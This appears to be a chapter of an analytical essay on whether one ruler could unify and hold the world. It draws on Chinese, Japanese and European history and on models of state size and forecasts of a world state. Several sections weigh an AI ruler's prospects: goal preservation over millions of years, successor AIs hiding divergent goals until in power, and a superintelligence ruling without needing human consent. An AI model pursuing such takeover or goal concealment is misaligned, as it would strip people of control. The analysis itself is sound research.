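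By 1801 every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies. Some states may have adopted primogeniture because they were already stable. Even so, the pattern suggests that succession problems depend partly on institutions, which a ruler can improve, and are not fixed by a state's size.

### A ruler that does not die

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian states. Stalin and Mao kept control until they died, but their successors had less faith in the system and relaxed it. Caplan worried that technology could remove this weakness, for example by extending a dictator's life or identifying which possible successors were truly loyal. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another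 thousand.

An AI ruler would not grow old. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that artificial general intelligence could let an institution keep the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument relies on computers being able to store information almost without error. Suppose an AI stores five copies of its goals in separate places, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being damaged in a given year, and repairs any damaged copies at the end of each year. If the copies are damaged independently, three or more will be damaged in the same year only about once in 100 million years.

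Even if a goal is stored perfectly, an AI may not keep acting on it in the same way. The AI will meet situations that its designers did not foresee, and what it learns may change how it interprets the goal. Finnveden and his co-authors propose also storing the original AI, so that later ones can run it again and ask for its judgement. This would help with gradual drift, but not with a flaw that all the copies shared.

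An AI might also want to replace itself with a more capable version, which would raise another succession problem. The old version would have to make sure that the new one shared its goals before handing over power, since it might be too weak to take it back afterwards. Testing may not be enough, because a successor with different goals would have a reason to hide them until it was in charge. If each replacement had a 1 per cent chance of changing the ruler's goals, the original goals would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 replacements.

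A handover could even divide control between two versions. If the new version took over region by region, each would control different machines for a while, and if their goals differed, they would be in much the same position as Alexander's generals.

The AI could avoid these dangers by refusing to upgrade. A ruler with competitors could not refuse for long, because they would overtake it. A ruler of the whole world might be able to wait until it had found a very reliable way to pass on its goals. The possibility of an ageless ruler is therefore a strong reply to the cases in which death caused the break-up. Such a ruler would avoid the regular crises that every human dynasty faced. It would still have to work out how to preserve its goals when it upgraded, but it would have both the time and the motive to do so.

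### Empires without rivals

Every empire in the samples had independent peoples beyond its borders, but a world ruler would not. The frontier of a round empire on a globe grows until the empire covers half the surface, and then it shrinks. At 90 per cent of the surface, the frontier is only 60 per cent as long as it was at half, and at 100 per cent there is none. (Real frontiers follow coasts and mountains, but they too disappear when nothing is left outside.) A ruler who has passed the halfway point therefore has less frontier to defend after each conquest, though he must still maintain control inside the realm.

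Rivals also helped to end empires indirectly, by sheltering rebels, paying disloyal generals and giving unhappy provinces another power to turn to. Like Bostrom, Caplan thought that comparison with freer and richer countries had undermined faith in earlier totalitarian states, and that a world government would not face such comparison.

A world empire would have no outsiders to threaten it. If outsiders caused half of the yearly risk of collapse in Arbesman's sample, removing them would double the average lifespan to 440 years and raise the chance of lasting 1,000 years from 1 to 10 per cent. If they caused nine tenths of the risk, the average would rise to 2,200 years and the chance to 63 per cent. Nobody knows the true share, partly because invasion and internal conflict often came together, as they did in Rome.

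The calculation also assumes that internal risk would stay the same, but a common enemy can give provinces and generals a reason to stay united. Alexander's generals turned on one another when no foreign power was strong enough to threaten them. A human ruler of the world might therefore face more rebellion than the rulers in the samples. A unified superintelligence would not need a foreign threat to keep its own instances together, but it would still have to control any humans it left alive.

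## Unifications that lasted

China and Japan are the strongest historical cases against the view that large realms soon break up for good. China reunified after every division, and in Japan one family of shoguns, or military rulers, kept the peace among some 260 armed lords for about 250 years. By contrast, nobody reunited Alexander's empire or Charlemagne's for long.

### Qin and Han China

In the fourth century BC, seven large states fought one another for control of China. Qin, in the west, was one of the weaker ones until its minister Shang Yang began to reorganise it for war in 356 BC. Officials registered households, so the state knew whom it could tax and conscript. They also grouped neighbours together and punished the whole group if nobody reported a member's crime, which let the state watch a large population with little effort. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered its six remaining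 rivals, and its king became the First Emperor.

Qin Shi Huang replaced the conquered kings with appointed officials. Each of his 36 provinces had a civil governor, a military commander and an inspector, none of whom could leave his post to a son. A governor who wanted to rebel therefore had to win over the commander without alarming the inspector. The emperor also imposed one script and one set of coins, weights and measures. People in different regions spoke differently, but their officials could all read the same order, and a measure of tax grain was the same size everywhere. In Williamson's model, such standards would raise α, the share of the ruler's intentions that each level carries out.

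The Qin empire lasted 15 years. After the First Emperor died in 210 BC, courtiers tricked his eldest son into suicide and enthroned a younger one. The next year, rain delayed a group of conscripts on their way to the frontier, and they rebelled. The historian Sima Qian wrote about a century later that the penalty for lateness was death, so they risked nothing extra by rebelling. If that is true, Qin had made its punishments too harsh to deter anyone already in trouble. But Qin laws that archaeologists found in 1975 set only fines for arriving late for labour service, so Sima Qian may have exaggerated. The revolt spread through the conquered states, and Qin fell within three years.

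Liu Bang, a former minor official who founded the Han dynasty in 202 BC, went more slowly. He kept appointed governors in the west but left most of the east to subordinate kings, at first mainly allies and later his own relatives. In 154 BC seven of these kings rebelled, and the court defeated them in about three months. It then began appointing the kingdoms' senior officials itself, and from 127 BC it weakened the kings further by having them divide their lands among their sons. In Charlemagne's empire, divided inheritance weakened the central government instead, because it split the ruler's own lands. By AD 2 the Han government had registered nearly 60 million people. Apart from a usurper's reign and the civil war that followed, the dynasty lasted until AD 220.

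The Han kept most of Qin's instruments of government, but took about a century to extend them over the whole country and demanded less from the population (the land tax was a thirtieth of the harvest for much of the period). Qin's collapse is therefore better evidence against imposing harsh rule quickly on a new conquest than against governing a large territory at all.

Later dynasties also chose officials by examination, a practice that began around AD 600 and became a main route to high office under the Song dynasty (960–1279). Families throughout the country spent years teaching their sons the same texts in the hope of a post that only the emperor could give, which gave local elites a reason to want the empire to survive. The court abolished the examinations in 1905, seven years before the last dynasty fell. Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, found that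 the prefectures that had held the largest quotas of successful candidates relative to their population produced more revolutionaries after the abolition.

### How much of the time China was united

China was united for 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BC to 1911, or 54 per cent, according to *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023). *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) gives 1,008 years under one ruler between AD 0 and 1800, or 56 per cent. Both papers take their figures from earlier work by Ko and Sng, but the two counts must apply different standards. Otherwise, China would have been united for only 134 of the 332 years before AD 0 and after 1800, although the Han and the Qing ruled for most of that time.

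The standard for unity matters because China's borders moved. Fairbank Center's *The Great Unity Debate* contrasts the relatively small Ming empire with the Qing, who ruled vast territories where most people were not Han Chinese. The historian Ge Jianxiong counts only 81 years of unity, from 1759 to 1840, if unity means holding everything the Qing held at their height. He counts about 950 years, or 45 per cent, if a dynasty only had to roughly restore its predecessor's territory and keep the peace in the heartland. AM Digital's *What Do We Learn by Viewing the First Sino-Japanese War* points out that traditional historians also made China look more continuous than it was by arranging the past as a single line of legitimate dynasties.

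By all but the strictest count, one government ruled most of China for about half of two thousand years. The country was sometimes divided for long periods, once for more than 250 years, until 589, so a dynasty's subjects could not count on unity. But later rulers were able to reunite it. According to Ko and colleagues, no empire after Rome held a large part of Europe together for more than a few decades. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 by 1300, while fewer than 80 states in total ruled any part of China from AD 0 to 1800.

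### Tokugawa Japan

In the mid-sixteenth century, Japan's emperor and shogun had little power, and dozens of warlords fought one another. One of them, Oda Nobunaga, controlled about a third of the country when one of his generals turned on him in 1582. Another general, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, avenged him and finished unifying the country by 1590, often letting lords who submitted keep their land. Hideyoshi died in 1598, leaving a five-year-old heir, and the men he had appointed to protect the boy went to war with one another.

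Tokugawa Ieyasu won that war in 1600 and became shogun in 1603. Two years later he handed the title to an adult son but kept most of the power until he died in 1616. His successor was therefore already in office when he died. Ieyasu had also destroyed Hideyoshi's heir in 1615.

The peace relied on making rebellion harder to organise. In 1588 Hideyoshi had ordered farmers to hand over their swords, spears and guns, telling them that the metal would go into a statue of the Buddha. This "sword hunt" did not collect every weapon, and many villages later had guns for driving off animals. But it helped separate farmers from warriors, as did rules that tied farmers to their fields and moved most warriors into castle towns.

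In 1615 the shogunate told each lord to keep one castle in his domain and demolish the rest. If each castle takes two months to besiege, an army can subdue a lord with one castle in two months instead of the ten it would need if he had five. Lords also needed the shogunate's permission to repair their remaining castle and to marry into one another's families.

Under alternate attendance, compulsory from 1635, most lords spent every other year in Edo (now Tokyo), where their wives and heirs had to live permanently. About half the lords were in the shogun's city at any time, and a lord who rebelled from home left his family in the shogun's custody. Travelling with hundreds or even thousands of retainers and maintaining mansions in Edo often took up more than half of a domain's spending, which left less for soldiers. The lords paid for this supervision themselves, whereas the ruler in Sng's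 example had to pay ever more for loyalty.

They also demanded little from day to day. Each lord collected taxes, ran courts and kept an army, and many issued paper money. The shogun could confiscate a domain or move its lord, and he controlled foreign relations, but he levied no regular tax on the domains. His income came mainly from his own lands, which together with those of his direct retainers produced about a quarter of the country's assessed harvest. The peace is therefore good evidence that one ruler can prevent war among hundreds of armed subordinates, but it gives little evidence of whether he could have run their domains himself.

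Tokugawa rule ended after American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports. In 1862 the shogunate relaxed alternate attendance so that lords could spend more on defence, and their families went home. Chōshū and Satsuma, two large domains in the south-west, bought Western weapons. Chōshū beat back the shogun's forces in 1866, and the two domains led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in 1868. The shogunate had let the lords keep their armies, which became a threat to it only after two centuries, when foreigners upset the balance of power within Japan.

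### Whether rivals stop a conqueror

Before anyone can rule a whole region, he has to defeat its other states, and Hume expected them to join forces against him. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz turned this into a general rule, "hegemony leads to balance", which he believed had held in every century. But *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) points out that scholars had derived the rule almost entirely from modern Europe and the world system that grew out of it.

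*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) used eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, including Assyria, ancient India, the rise of Rome, China's warring states and the Americas before Columbus. It found no general tendency towards a balance of power. Conquerors often won because the states they threatened failed to unite or united too late.

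States may fail to unite against a conqueror even when they would all gain from stopping him. Suppose he threatens six states, and four of them must fight to stop him. Each state that fights loses 12, and if he is stopped, all six gain 30, whether or not they fought. A state that expects exactly three others to fight should join them, for a net gain of 18. If it expects only two others to fight, joining would lose it 12 without stopping him. If it expects four others to fight, it can stay out and still gain 30. The conqueror can make cooperation harder by offering one of the six a separate peace.

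Wohlforth and colleagues argue that whether powers balance each other or one dominates depends largely on whether a conqueror can absorb and administer what he takes, and whether new powers enter from outside the region. Eight chosen cases cannot show how often balancing fails, but they are enough to refute a universal rule. A reviewer of four books on the subject came to a similar conclusion in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, although he thought a weaker form of the theory might survive.

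Victoria Hui, who wrote the China chapter in the book by Kaufman and colleagues, had already compared the warring states with early modern Europe in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). She argued that Qin won by combining Shang Yang's reforms with ruthless diplomacy. It bribed its rivals' ministers, broke up their alliances and attacked them one at a time. European rulers also wanted to dominate their neighbours, but they relied on loans, mercenaries and the sale of offices, which weakened their states. Hui denies that either outcome was inevitable. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues object that other Chinese states made similar reforms, so the reforms alone cannot explain why Qin won. Hui's account also relies on Qin's diplomacy, but it is hard to separate the effects of strategy from those of geography by comparing only two regions.

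### A threat from one side

Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) is mainly about why nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. After it fell, western rulers lost the ability to tax and count their subjects, and landowners, bishops and later cities took over much of their power. In China, conquerors could usually revive the population registers and the tax system. Scheidel also points to Europe's fragmented geography and its distance from the steppe, the belt of grassland from which mounted nomads repeatedly attacked China.

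Ko and colleagues built a model of invasion from the steppe in which a continent is a line with invaders at one end or both. In the model, an army gets weaker with the square of its distance from the capital, and its cost rises with the square of its strength.

Suppose the continent has length 1 and yields 360 a year in tax. An army loses 40 × t² in strength at distance t, and its cost is the square of its initial strength. An empire with its capital in the middle needs an army of 10 + 40 × 0.5² = 20 to hold both ends against a threat of strength 10. That army costs 20² = 400, more than the empire collects. Two states, each with 180 in tax and a capital a quarter of the continent's length from its frontier, need armies of only 12.5, which cost about 156 each, so both can afford them.

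If the only threat is at one end but has a strength of 15, an empire with its capital a quarter of the way in needs an army of 17.5, which costs 306, and it can pay. If two states share the continent, the exposed one collects only 180 in tax and cannot pay for its defence, which would cost 225 even with its capital on the frontier. A severe threat from one side therefore favours one large state, while milder threats from two sides favour several smaller ones. China's dangerous frontier was in the north, whereas Europe faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim powers on different sides.

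To test this, Ko and colleagues compared nomadic attacks, which averaged 2.5 per decade, with political unity in each decade from 220 BC to AD 1839. An extra attack made unity about 1 percentage point less likely in the same decade and about 2 points more likely in the next. Because unity tended to persist, a lasting increase of one attack per decade raised its long-run probability by 6.3 to 8.3 points. Nomads attacked more often in dry periods and less often in wet ones, so Ko and colleagues also used records of droughts and floods to check the direction of causation. This gave a larger estimate, about 20 points, but they warn that bad weather could have affected unity in other ways.

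HKU Business School's *States And Wars* describes research with newer data that similarly found that wars with nomads and internal rebellions strengthened unity, while wars between farming states entrenched division. Ko and colleagues could not run the same test for Europe because the records there give the number of states only once a century. They rely instead on the history of Rome and the Carolingians, which fits the model but could also have other explanations, such as the Frankish custom of dividing the inheritance.

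### Mountains and farmland

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested an older explanation, popularised by the geographer Jared Diamond, that mountains and seas kept Europe divided. An obvious difficulty is that China unified even though more than 33 per cent of China proper lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

They divided the world's land (except Antarctica) into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. In 1000 BC every hexagon is a separate state. The simulation then runs for 500 rounds of five years, and neighbouring hexagons with good farmland are the likeliest to fight. If states i and j control farmland worth Y_i and Y_j, the chance that i wins the contested hexagon is

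Y_i/(Y_i + Y_j) × 1/(1 + z)

where z measures how much rough ground, heat or cold gets in the way. On easy ground, where z is 0, a state with nine times its neighbour's farmland wins 90 per cent of the time. In very rugged country, where z is 2, it wins 30 per cent of the time, and two thirds of wars end with no victor.

Unity here is the sum of the squares of each state's share of a region, so one state gives 1 and five equal states give 0.2. On average over 30 simulations, China passed 0.5 around AD 500 and came close to 1 by 1500, while Europe was still at about 0.2. China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, so they do not break up the large fertile plain in the north. A state that won the plain had enough resources to conquer the rest, and its weaker neighbours had little reason to hold out. Europe's mountains and seas separate several productive areas of similar size.

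When every hexagon had equally good land, China still united first. When all obstacles to conquest were gone but the differences in farmland remained, China again united first, and an empire from eastern Europe conquered the west a few centuries later. China and Europe united at about the same pace only when both the obstacles and the differences in farmland were gone.

The simulation has no alliances or succession crises, and it produces nothing like the Mongol Empire. It also makes large states easy to hold. Border hexagons can break away, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues made this rare so that it would not be the main cause of Europe's division. A state that covered all of Europe would lose about 90 of its 1,285 hexagons in 250 years. In the version without obstacles, no hexagons break away. The results are good evidence about where conquest is likely to create a large state, but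 they cannot show whether the conqueror could govern it.

Terrain also cannot explain why China was united in 700 and divided in 950, since the mountains had not changed. The steppe theory might explain such changes, because the number of attacks varied. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues added the steppe to their simulation, China united slightly faster, so both explanations may well be right.

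### From a region to the world

The Tokugawa ruled only a group of islands, and China proper covers about 2 per cent of the world's land. But the Qing governed more than a third of humanity in 1820, by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, using messengers on horseback and officials who stole from the state. If there is a limit to how many people one government can rule, it is higher than that. Neither dynasty needed subordinates who shared its goals. An AI that could rely on its own copies would have such subordinates from the start, which would give it an advantage over both dynasties.

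Outsiders affected the unity of both China and Japan. The steppe threat may have helped to hold China together, and twice, in 1279 and 1644, invaders from the north took over and went on to rule the whole country. The Tokugawa peace began to fail when American ships arrived. But *Ge Jianxiong on unity and division in China's history* argues that most of China's divisions before modern times came from within, with little foreign influence. With no outsiders, a world ruler would be safe from the kind of shock that ended the shogunate, but generals could still divide up the territory, as they did in the Han empire.

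The two models of unification leave out revolts that start in the interior, which is where any revolt against a world ruler would have to start. Because of this omission, both might seem to favour a world ruler. In the model by Ko and colleagues, an empire that faces no outside threat needs no army, whereas separate states have to arm against each other. In the simulation, only hexagons that border another state can break away, so a state that covered all the land could never lose any.

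## The growth of states and forecasts of a world state

The Qing and the Tokugawa united large regions, but nobody has united the world. The largest states have grown enormously over the past 5,000 years, and several researchers have projected this growth to estimate when one state might cover the whole Earth.

### Fewer and larger states

In the 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and only 193 at the time of the lecture. He thought war had merged the villages, but mainly where the losers had nowhere to go. In the Amazon, a defeated village could clear another piece of forest and live as well as before. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley was full, a defeated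 village had to stay and obey the winner. Villages became chiefdoms (groups of villages under one chief), and some chiefdoms became small states. Defeated peoples have even less chance of escape today, because states claim nearly all the land on Earth.

These early unions were fragile. The chief of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, let the chiefs he had conquered stay in office, and in the sixteenth century one of them stopped paying tribute. In Virginia, Powhatan replaced conquered chiefs with his own brothers and sons, whom he trusted more.

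A simple count of states gives Nauru the same weight as Canada. Taagepera therefore used an "effective number" of states, which gives large ones more weight. If p is each state's share of the world's land, the effective number is

N = 1/Σp²

Four equal states have an effective number of 4. If one state has 70 per cent of the land and three have 10 per cent each, the effective number is 1.9, and it reaches 1 only when one state has everything. Taagepera estimated that it was somewhere near a million before the first states formed, about 30 under the Mongols, and 9 in 1925. His areas for some of the largest states show the same growth (the shares leave out Antarctica):

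| State | Area in million km² | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, soon after 3000 BC | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| Persia, about 500 BC | 5.5 | 4% |
| Islamic Caliphate, about AD 750 | 11 | 8% |
| Mongol Empire, 1309 | 24 | 18% |
| British Empire, 1925 | 35 | 26% |

The size of the largest state grew in jumps. For more than two thousand years after Egypt's unification, no state exceeded 1.1 million square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the world's land. The Persian Empire then reached five times that size. Taagepera attributes the jump to better methods of governing at a distance, which let kings give provincial governors real power without losing control of them. He suggests that another jump began between 1600 and 1800, helped by the compass and later the telegraph.

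*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes a similar pattern in cities, which seem to reach a size they cannot exceed until conditions change. Somebody in 700 BC could have pointed to more than two thousand years of evidence that no ruler could hold more than 1 per cent of the world's land. The most land that human rulers have held is therefore weak evidence about how much a ruler with much better means of control could hold.

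When Taagepera measures states by population, however, the trend stops early. The effective number of states was about 1,000 five thousand years ago and had fallen to about 5 by AD 100, but the largest states' share of humanity has not grown since. The effective number was about 5 again after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995. The Qing ruled more than a third of humanity in 1820, whereas no state today rules even a fifth. Many of the states that set records for area did so by including land where few people lived, such as the Mongols' steppe and Britain's Australian desert and Canadian tundra. States have now claimed almost all such land, so setting a new record for area would require taking territory from another state.

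### Forecasts from the trend

According to Taagepera, the anthropologist Raoul Naroll studied past empires and in 1967 estimated a 50 per cent chance of a world state by 2200. Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. In 1973 Marano assumed that the largest empire's area grows by the same percentage every century, and calculated that it would fill the world's land by about 3500. In 1978 Carneiro projected that the number of political units would fall to one by about 2300. In an interview published with his 2005 lecture, he called the trend towards a world state irresistible but thought it would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

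Taagepera (1997) fitted an exponential curve to the effective number by area, with t as the year AD:

N = 1,300 × e^(−0.0019t)

The number falls to 1 when t = ln(1,300)/0.0019, or around the year 3800. He gave a world state a 50 per cent chance of existing by then. The actual values were as much as ten times higher or lower than the curve. An error of that size moves the date by ln(10)/0.0019, or about 1,200 years, so he thought a world state very unlikely before 2600. The population figures gave a date around 4300, but they fit the curve much less closely. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) moved the dates to about 3700 by area and 5000 by population, and to 4600 when they combined several measures. They warn that projections are not predictions.

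Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, used archaeological evidence instead of maps. They coded the political integration of 289 past societies covering 12,000 years and fitted a quadratic curve (one that includes the square of time). They concluded that a world state would probably appear by AD 5000, but acknowledged that the method might have serious problems.

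A simple calculation with Carneiro's figures shows how easily such dates move. Suppose the number of political units falls by a constant percentage each year, from U₁ to U₂ over T years. It will then reach one after another

T × ln(U₂)/ln(U₁/U₂)

years. Carneiro put the peak at half a million units in 1500 BC in his lecture, but at 600,000 around 1000 BC in 1978. The economists Alberto Alesina, Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg counted 74 countries in 1946. The choice of starting and finishing points has a large effect on the result:

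| Start | Finish | One state by about |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 in 1500 BC | 193 in 2005 | 4350 |
| 600,000 in 1000 BC | 193 in 2005 | 3970 |
| 500,000 in 1500 BC | 74 in 1946 | 3630 |
| 74 in 1946 | 193 in 2005 | never |

Adding 59 years of data to a record of about 3,500 years makes the predicted date some 700 years later. The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. An exponential curve eventually predicts less than one state, which is impossible, so the trend must break down at some point. In earlier work, Taagepera fitted the size of the largest state with an S-shaped curve that levels off as it approaches the world's total land area. The curve rose so slowly near the top that he did not expect a stable, almost worldwide empire within the next thousand years.

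### What the forecasters counted

In *The Problem With Polities* (2004), the anthropologist Paul Roscoe questioned whether researchers can identify political units consistently enough to make such forecasts. Taagepera's choices show the difficulty. He defined a state roughly as a coloured patch in a historical atlas, and for the time before states he guessed that groups of about ten people each controlled some 100 square kilometres. He counted India's princely states as part of the British Empire but left the countries of Eastern Europe out of the Soviet one because they remained formally separate. Counting the European Union as a single state would reduce today's total by 26.

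This is a serious problem for using the forecasts to judge the chance of a takeover, because a power that could defeat every government on Earth but left them all in office might not change the count.

Robert Graber, another anthropologist, objected in 2004 that a world state might not be just a matter of time. He proposed that states grow because of population pressure, the ratio of people to resources. On this view, states could stop growing, after millennia of growth, once the population stopped growing.

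Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, found that the twentieth century did not fit this theory well. Population pressure increased and there were many wars, but the average population of countries rose only modestly. He suggested that war and crowding may be necessary but not sufficient for states to merge, or that countries may have begun to unite voluntarily through the League of Nations and the United Nations. Population density statistically explained 75 per cent of the variation in voluntary federation. But he had only 11 observations, one per decade, and two things that both increase over a century will usually be correlated even if neither causes the other. Joining the United Nations also gives up far less independence than joining a state.

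### Wendt and the struggle for recognition

A forecast would be more convincing if it explained why states must keep merging. The political scientist Alexander Wendt tried to explain this in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He defined a world state as a global body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) reports that he guessed it would arrive in about 200 years, possibly after many setbacks.

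Wendt argued that people and nations want recognition as well as safety. They want others to treat them as having rights of their own and to accept what makes them distinct, and they sometimes risk their lives for this. He thought unequal recognition does not last because the weaker side keeps fighting for equality and suppressing that struggle takes a lot of resources. The stronger side is not satisfied either, since respect from someone it looks down on means little to it.

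As states come to recognise one another, they stop trying to destroy each other, but an aggressive state can still attack the rest. The others therefore promise to defend any state that is attacked. That works only while they choose to keep their promise. Recognition becomes a secure right only when some authority can stop states from opting out, and Wendt concluded that every arrangement short of a world state would eventually break down. Weapons of mass destruction add to the pressure for a world state because they make war between states more dangerous.

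Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that this left too little room for choice, since leaders and peoples who see a world state coming may decide to prevent it. Daniel Deudney, also a political scientist, would put nuclear weapons under controls that require several separate authorities to agree, so that no state could use them alone and no world government would own them all.

A world state might also never arise, even if it would be the only stable arrangement. Suppose that in each century there is a 10 per cent chance that a world state forms and a 10 per cent chance that war destroys civilisation first. The chance that one ever forms is then only 50 per cent, even if it would last forever once formed.

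Struggles for recognition also break states up. The Irish, the Algerians and the Bangladeshis fought to leave larger states, partly because they wanted others to recognise them as nations. Wendt could answer that small nations also need protection, which a world state could give them while leaving them their own governments. But his conclusion would then depend on what kind of world state they could join.

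Wendt expected unequal recognition to fail, so his argument does not imply that a conqueror will unite the world. However, neither of his reasons for this expectation clearly applies to an AI ruler, which might need few resources to suppress people and might not want their respect.

### More countries since 1945

The number of countries grew from 74 in 1946 to 193 today, mostly because European colonies became independent and because the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. The world's population grew faster, so the average country went from about 32 million people in 1946 to about 34 million in 2005.

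Taagepera calls decolonisation a small upward kink in his curve. It looks small on a graph covering 5,000 years, but the effective number by area rose from 9 in 1925 to 24 in 1995, and at the long-run rate of decline it would take about 500 years to fall back to 9. The curve predicts 29 for 1995, however, so the world was still slightly more concentrated than the trend implied. The British Empire had been far ahead of the trend, so its disappearance does not refute the trend. Taagepera also expected little further fragmentation. Even if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and India lost Kashmir and the Sikh region, the effective number would still be below 30.

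Jebari and Adler think some system of global governance will probably emerge within a few centuries, though it might be a close union of states rather than a single state. One of their reasons is that trade grew from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, and trading countries need shared rules and courts. But more trade can make it easier for countries to split up, because being small is much less of a disadvantage for a country that can sell freely abroad than for one that tariffs confine to its home market. For this reason, Alesina and his colleagues expected trade to increase the number of countries.

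### The best number of countries

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), by Alesina and Spolaore, models the size of countries. In the model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position represents both where he lives and which policies he wants, and each government sits in the middle of its country. Running a government costs k, however many people it serves. In a country with a share s of the world's population, each person therefore pays k/s, which falls as the country grows.

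The drawback of size is that more people live far from the government and its policies. Let g be the value of a government to somebody who gets exactly the policies he wants, and let a measure how fast this value falls with distance. The farthest citizens are s/2 from the government and the average citizen is s/4 away, so the average loss is g·a·s/4. The total burden per person is

k/s + g·a·s/4

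With N equal countries, s is 1/N, and the burden is lowest when

N = ½√(ga/k)

Suppose k is 1 and ga is 400. The best number of countries is then ten. Each person pays 10 for government and loses an average of 10 from unwanted policies, for a total burden of 20. With twenty countries, each person would pay 20 and lose an average of 5, for a total of 25. With a single world state, each person would pay only 1 but lose an average of 100, for a total of 101.

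The formula gives one country when ga/k is 4, but because the number of countries must be whole, one is best for any value up to 8. A world state is therefore best for its citizens if governments are expensive to duplicate or people want much the same things. Under Alesina and Spolaore's assumptions, the variety of people's wishes makes a world state a bad idea when ga/k is large.

### Voters and dictators

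If people vote on borders, the number of countries in the model settles at about √(ga/2k), which in the example is 14 instead of ten. People near a border pay the same tax as everyone else but lose twice as much as the average citizen from distant policies, so they have more reason to want a smaller country. When they break away, they do not count the cost to the people they leave behind, who must then fund their government with fewer taxpayers.

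A dictator does not need everyone's support. Suppose each ruler has to keep only a fraction δ of his subjects content to avoid a revolt, and the rulers draw the borders that leave them the most revenue in total. He can ignore the people farthest from the capital, so the number of countries becomes

N = √(δga/2k)

In the example, rulers who must satisfy half their subjects choose ten countries, those who must satisfy only 2 per cent choose two, and those who must satisfy only 0.5 per cent choose one. Rulers who need little support therefore prefer fewer and larger states than their subjects do.

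This helps explain the changes since 1945. Colonial governments had given most of their subjects no say, and independence gave the subjects' wishes much more weight. Freer trade and fewer wars between large powers also reduced the advantages of belonging to a large state. The model fits these events well, but it was written after most of them had happened, and nobody can measure g and a for the whole world. It therefore reasonably explains the breakup of empires, but it can't be used to calculate how many countries there should be.

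For a superintelligence that was indifferent to its subjects and did not need their support, δ would be close to zero. People's differing wishes, which favour smaller countries in a democracy, would give it no reason to divide the world, and each additional government would cost it another k. People could still resist it, but machines that could defeat a revolt would reduce the number of people it had to keep content.

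The model assumes that a government costs the same however many people it rules. This leaves out the rising cost of control, which the economic argument against a world ruler depends on, so the model does not show that the superintelligence could run such a realm.

### What could end the competition between states

States have grown while competing with one another, so extrapolating from their history assumes that they will keep competing in much the same way. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes three developments that could stop competition from shaping the future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage, separate powers could agree to restrain themselves and enforce the agreement, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its rivals.

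Assadi expects competition to continue if there is no world government, no strong agreements and no easy defence. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a world government, the same chance of strong agreements if no world government arises, and the same chance of easy defence if neither of the others happens. The chance that none of them happens is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. Assadi does not defend any particular figures, but the calculation illustrates that a world state is one of several possible outcomes. If defence became very easy, the states that existed at the time might last indefinitely, and the trend towards larger states would stop.

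History also supports conflicting forecasts. Assadi points out that life has developed from single cells to animal societies, and human groups from bands to superpowers, which suggests that a world state could come next. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and every period of history has had competing powers. The trend shows that past limits on the size of states were not permanent, but we cannot infer from it whether the next limit will be permanent.

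A trend in the size of existing states also does not show where a new power will come from. In AD 600, someone predicting which state would control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires. Islam did not yet exist, but within about a century Muslim armies had conquered most of the region.

Assadi also suggests that faster economic growth could let one country conquer the world. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar acceleration might raise another country's share from 15 per cent to 95. This would require much more growth than Britain achieved. Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, while the other country's would have to grow about 108-fold. An AI that could rapidly build and run its own factories might achieve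 this, especially if its rivals could not copy it. A world state could then arrive centuries before any of the dates that Taagepera calculated.

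## Whether conquest still pays

The economic argument against a world ruler usually relies on the rising cost of control. Other writers argue that conquest yields less than it used to, because an invader cannot seize the wealth of a modern economy. If they are right, conquest should stop paying sooner today than it did for Rome.

### Angell's illusion

The journalist Norman Angell made this argument famous shortly before the First World War with *The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1909). He challenged the belief that a nation's prosperity depends on its military power, a belief he thought was driving the naval race between Britain and Germany. He argued that modern wealth rests on credit and contracts, so a German invader who looted the Bank of England would also ruin German merchants, who relied on English credit. If the invader respected property instead, the wealth would stay with its owners.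 Angell wrote that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German gained a single mark's worth of Alsatian property.

He also noted that small countries could borrow more cheaply than great powers. A Belgian bond paying 3 a year sold for 96 and a German one for 82, so lenders earned a return of about 3.1 per cent on the Belgian bond and 3.7 per cent on the German one. These prices show that a country can be creditworthy without being powerful, but they don't rule out gains from conquest.

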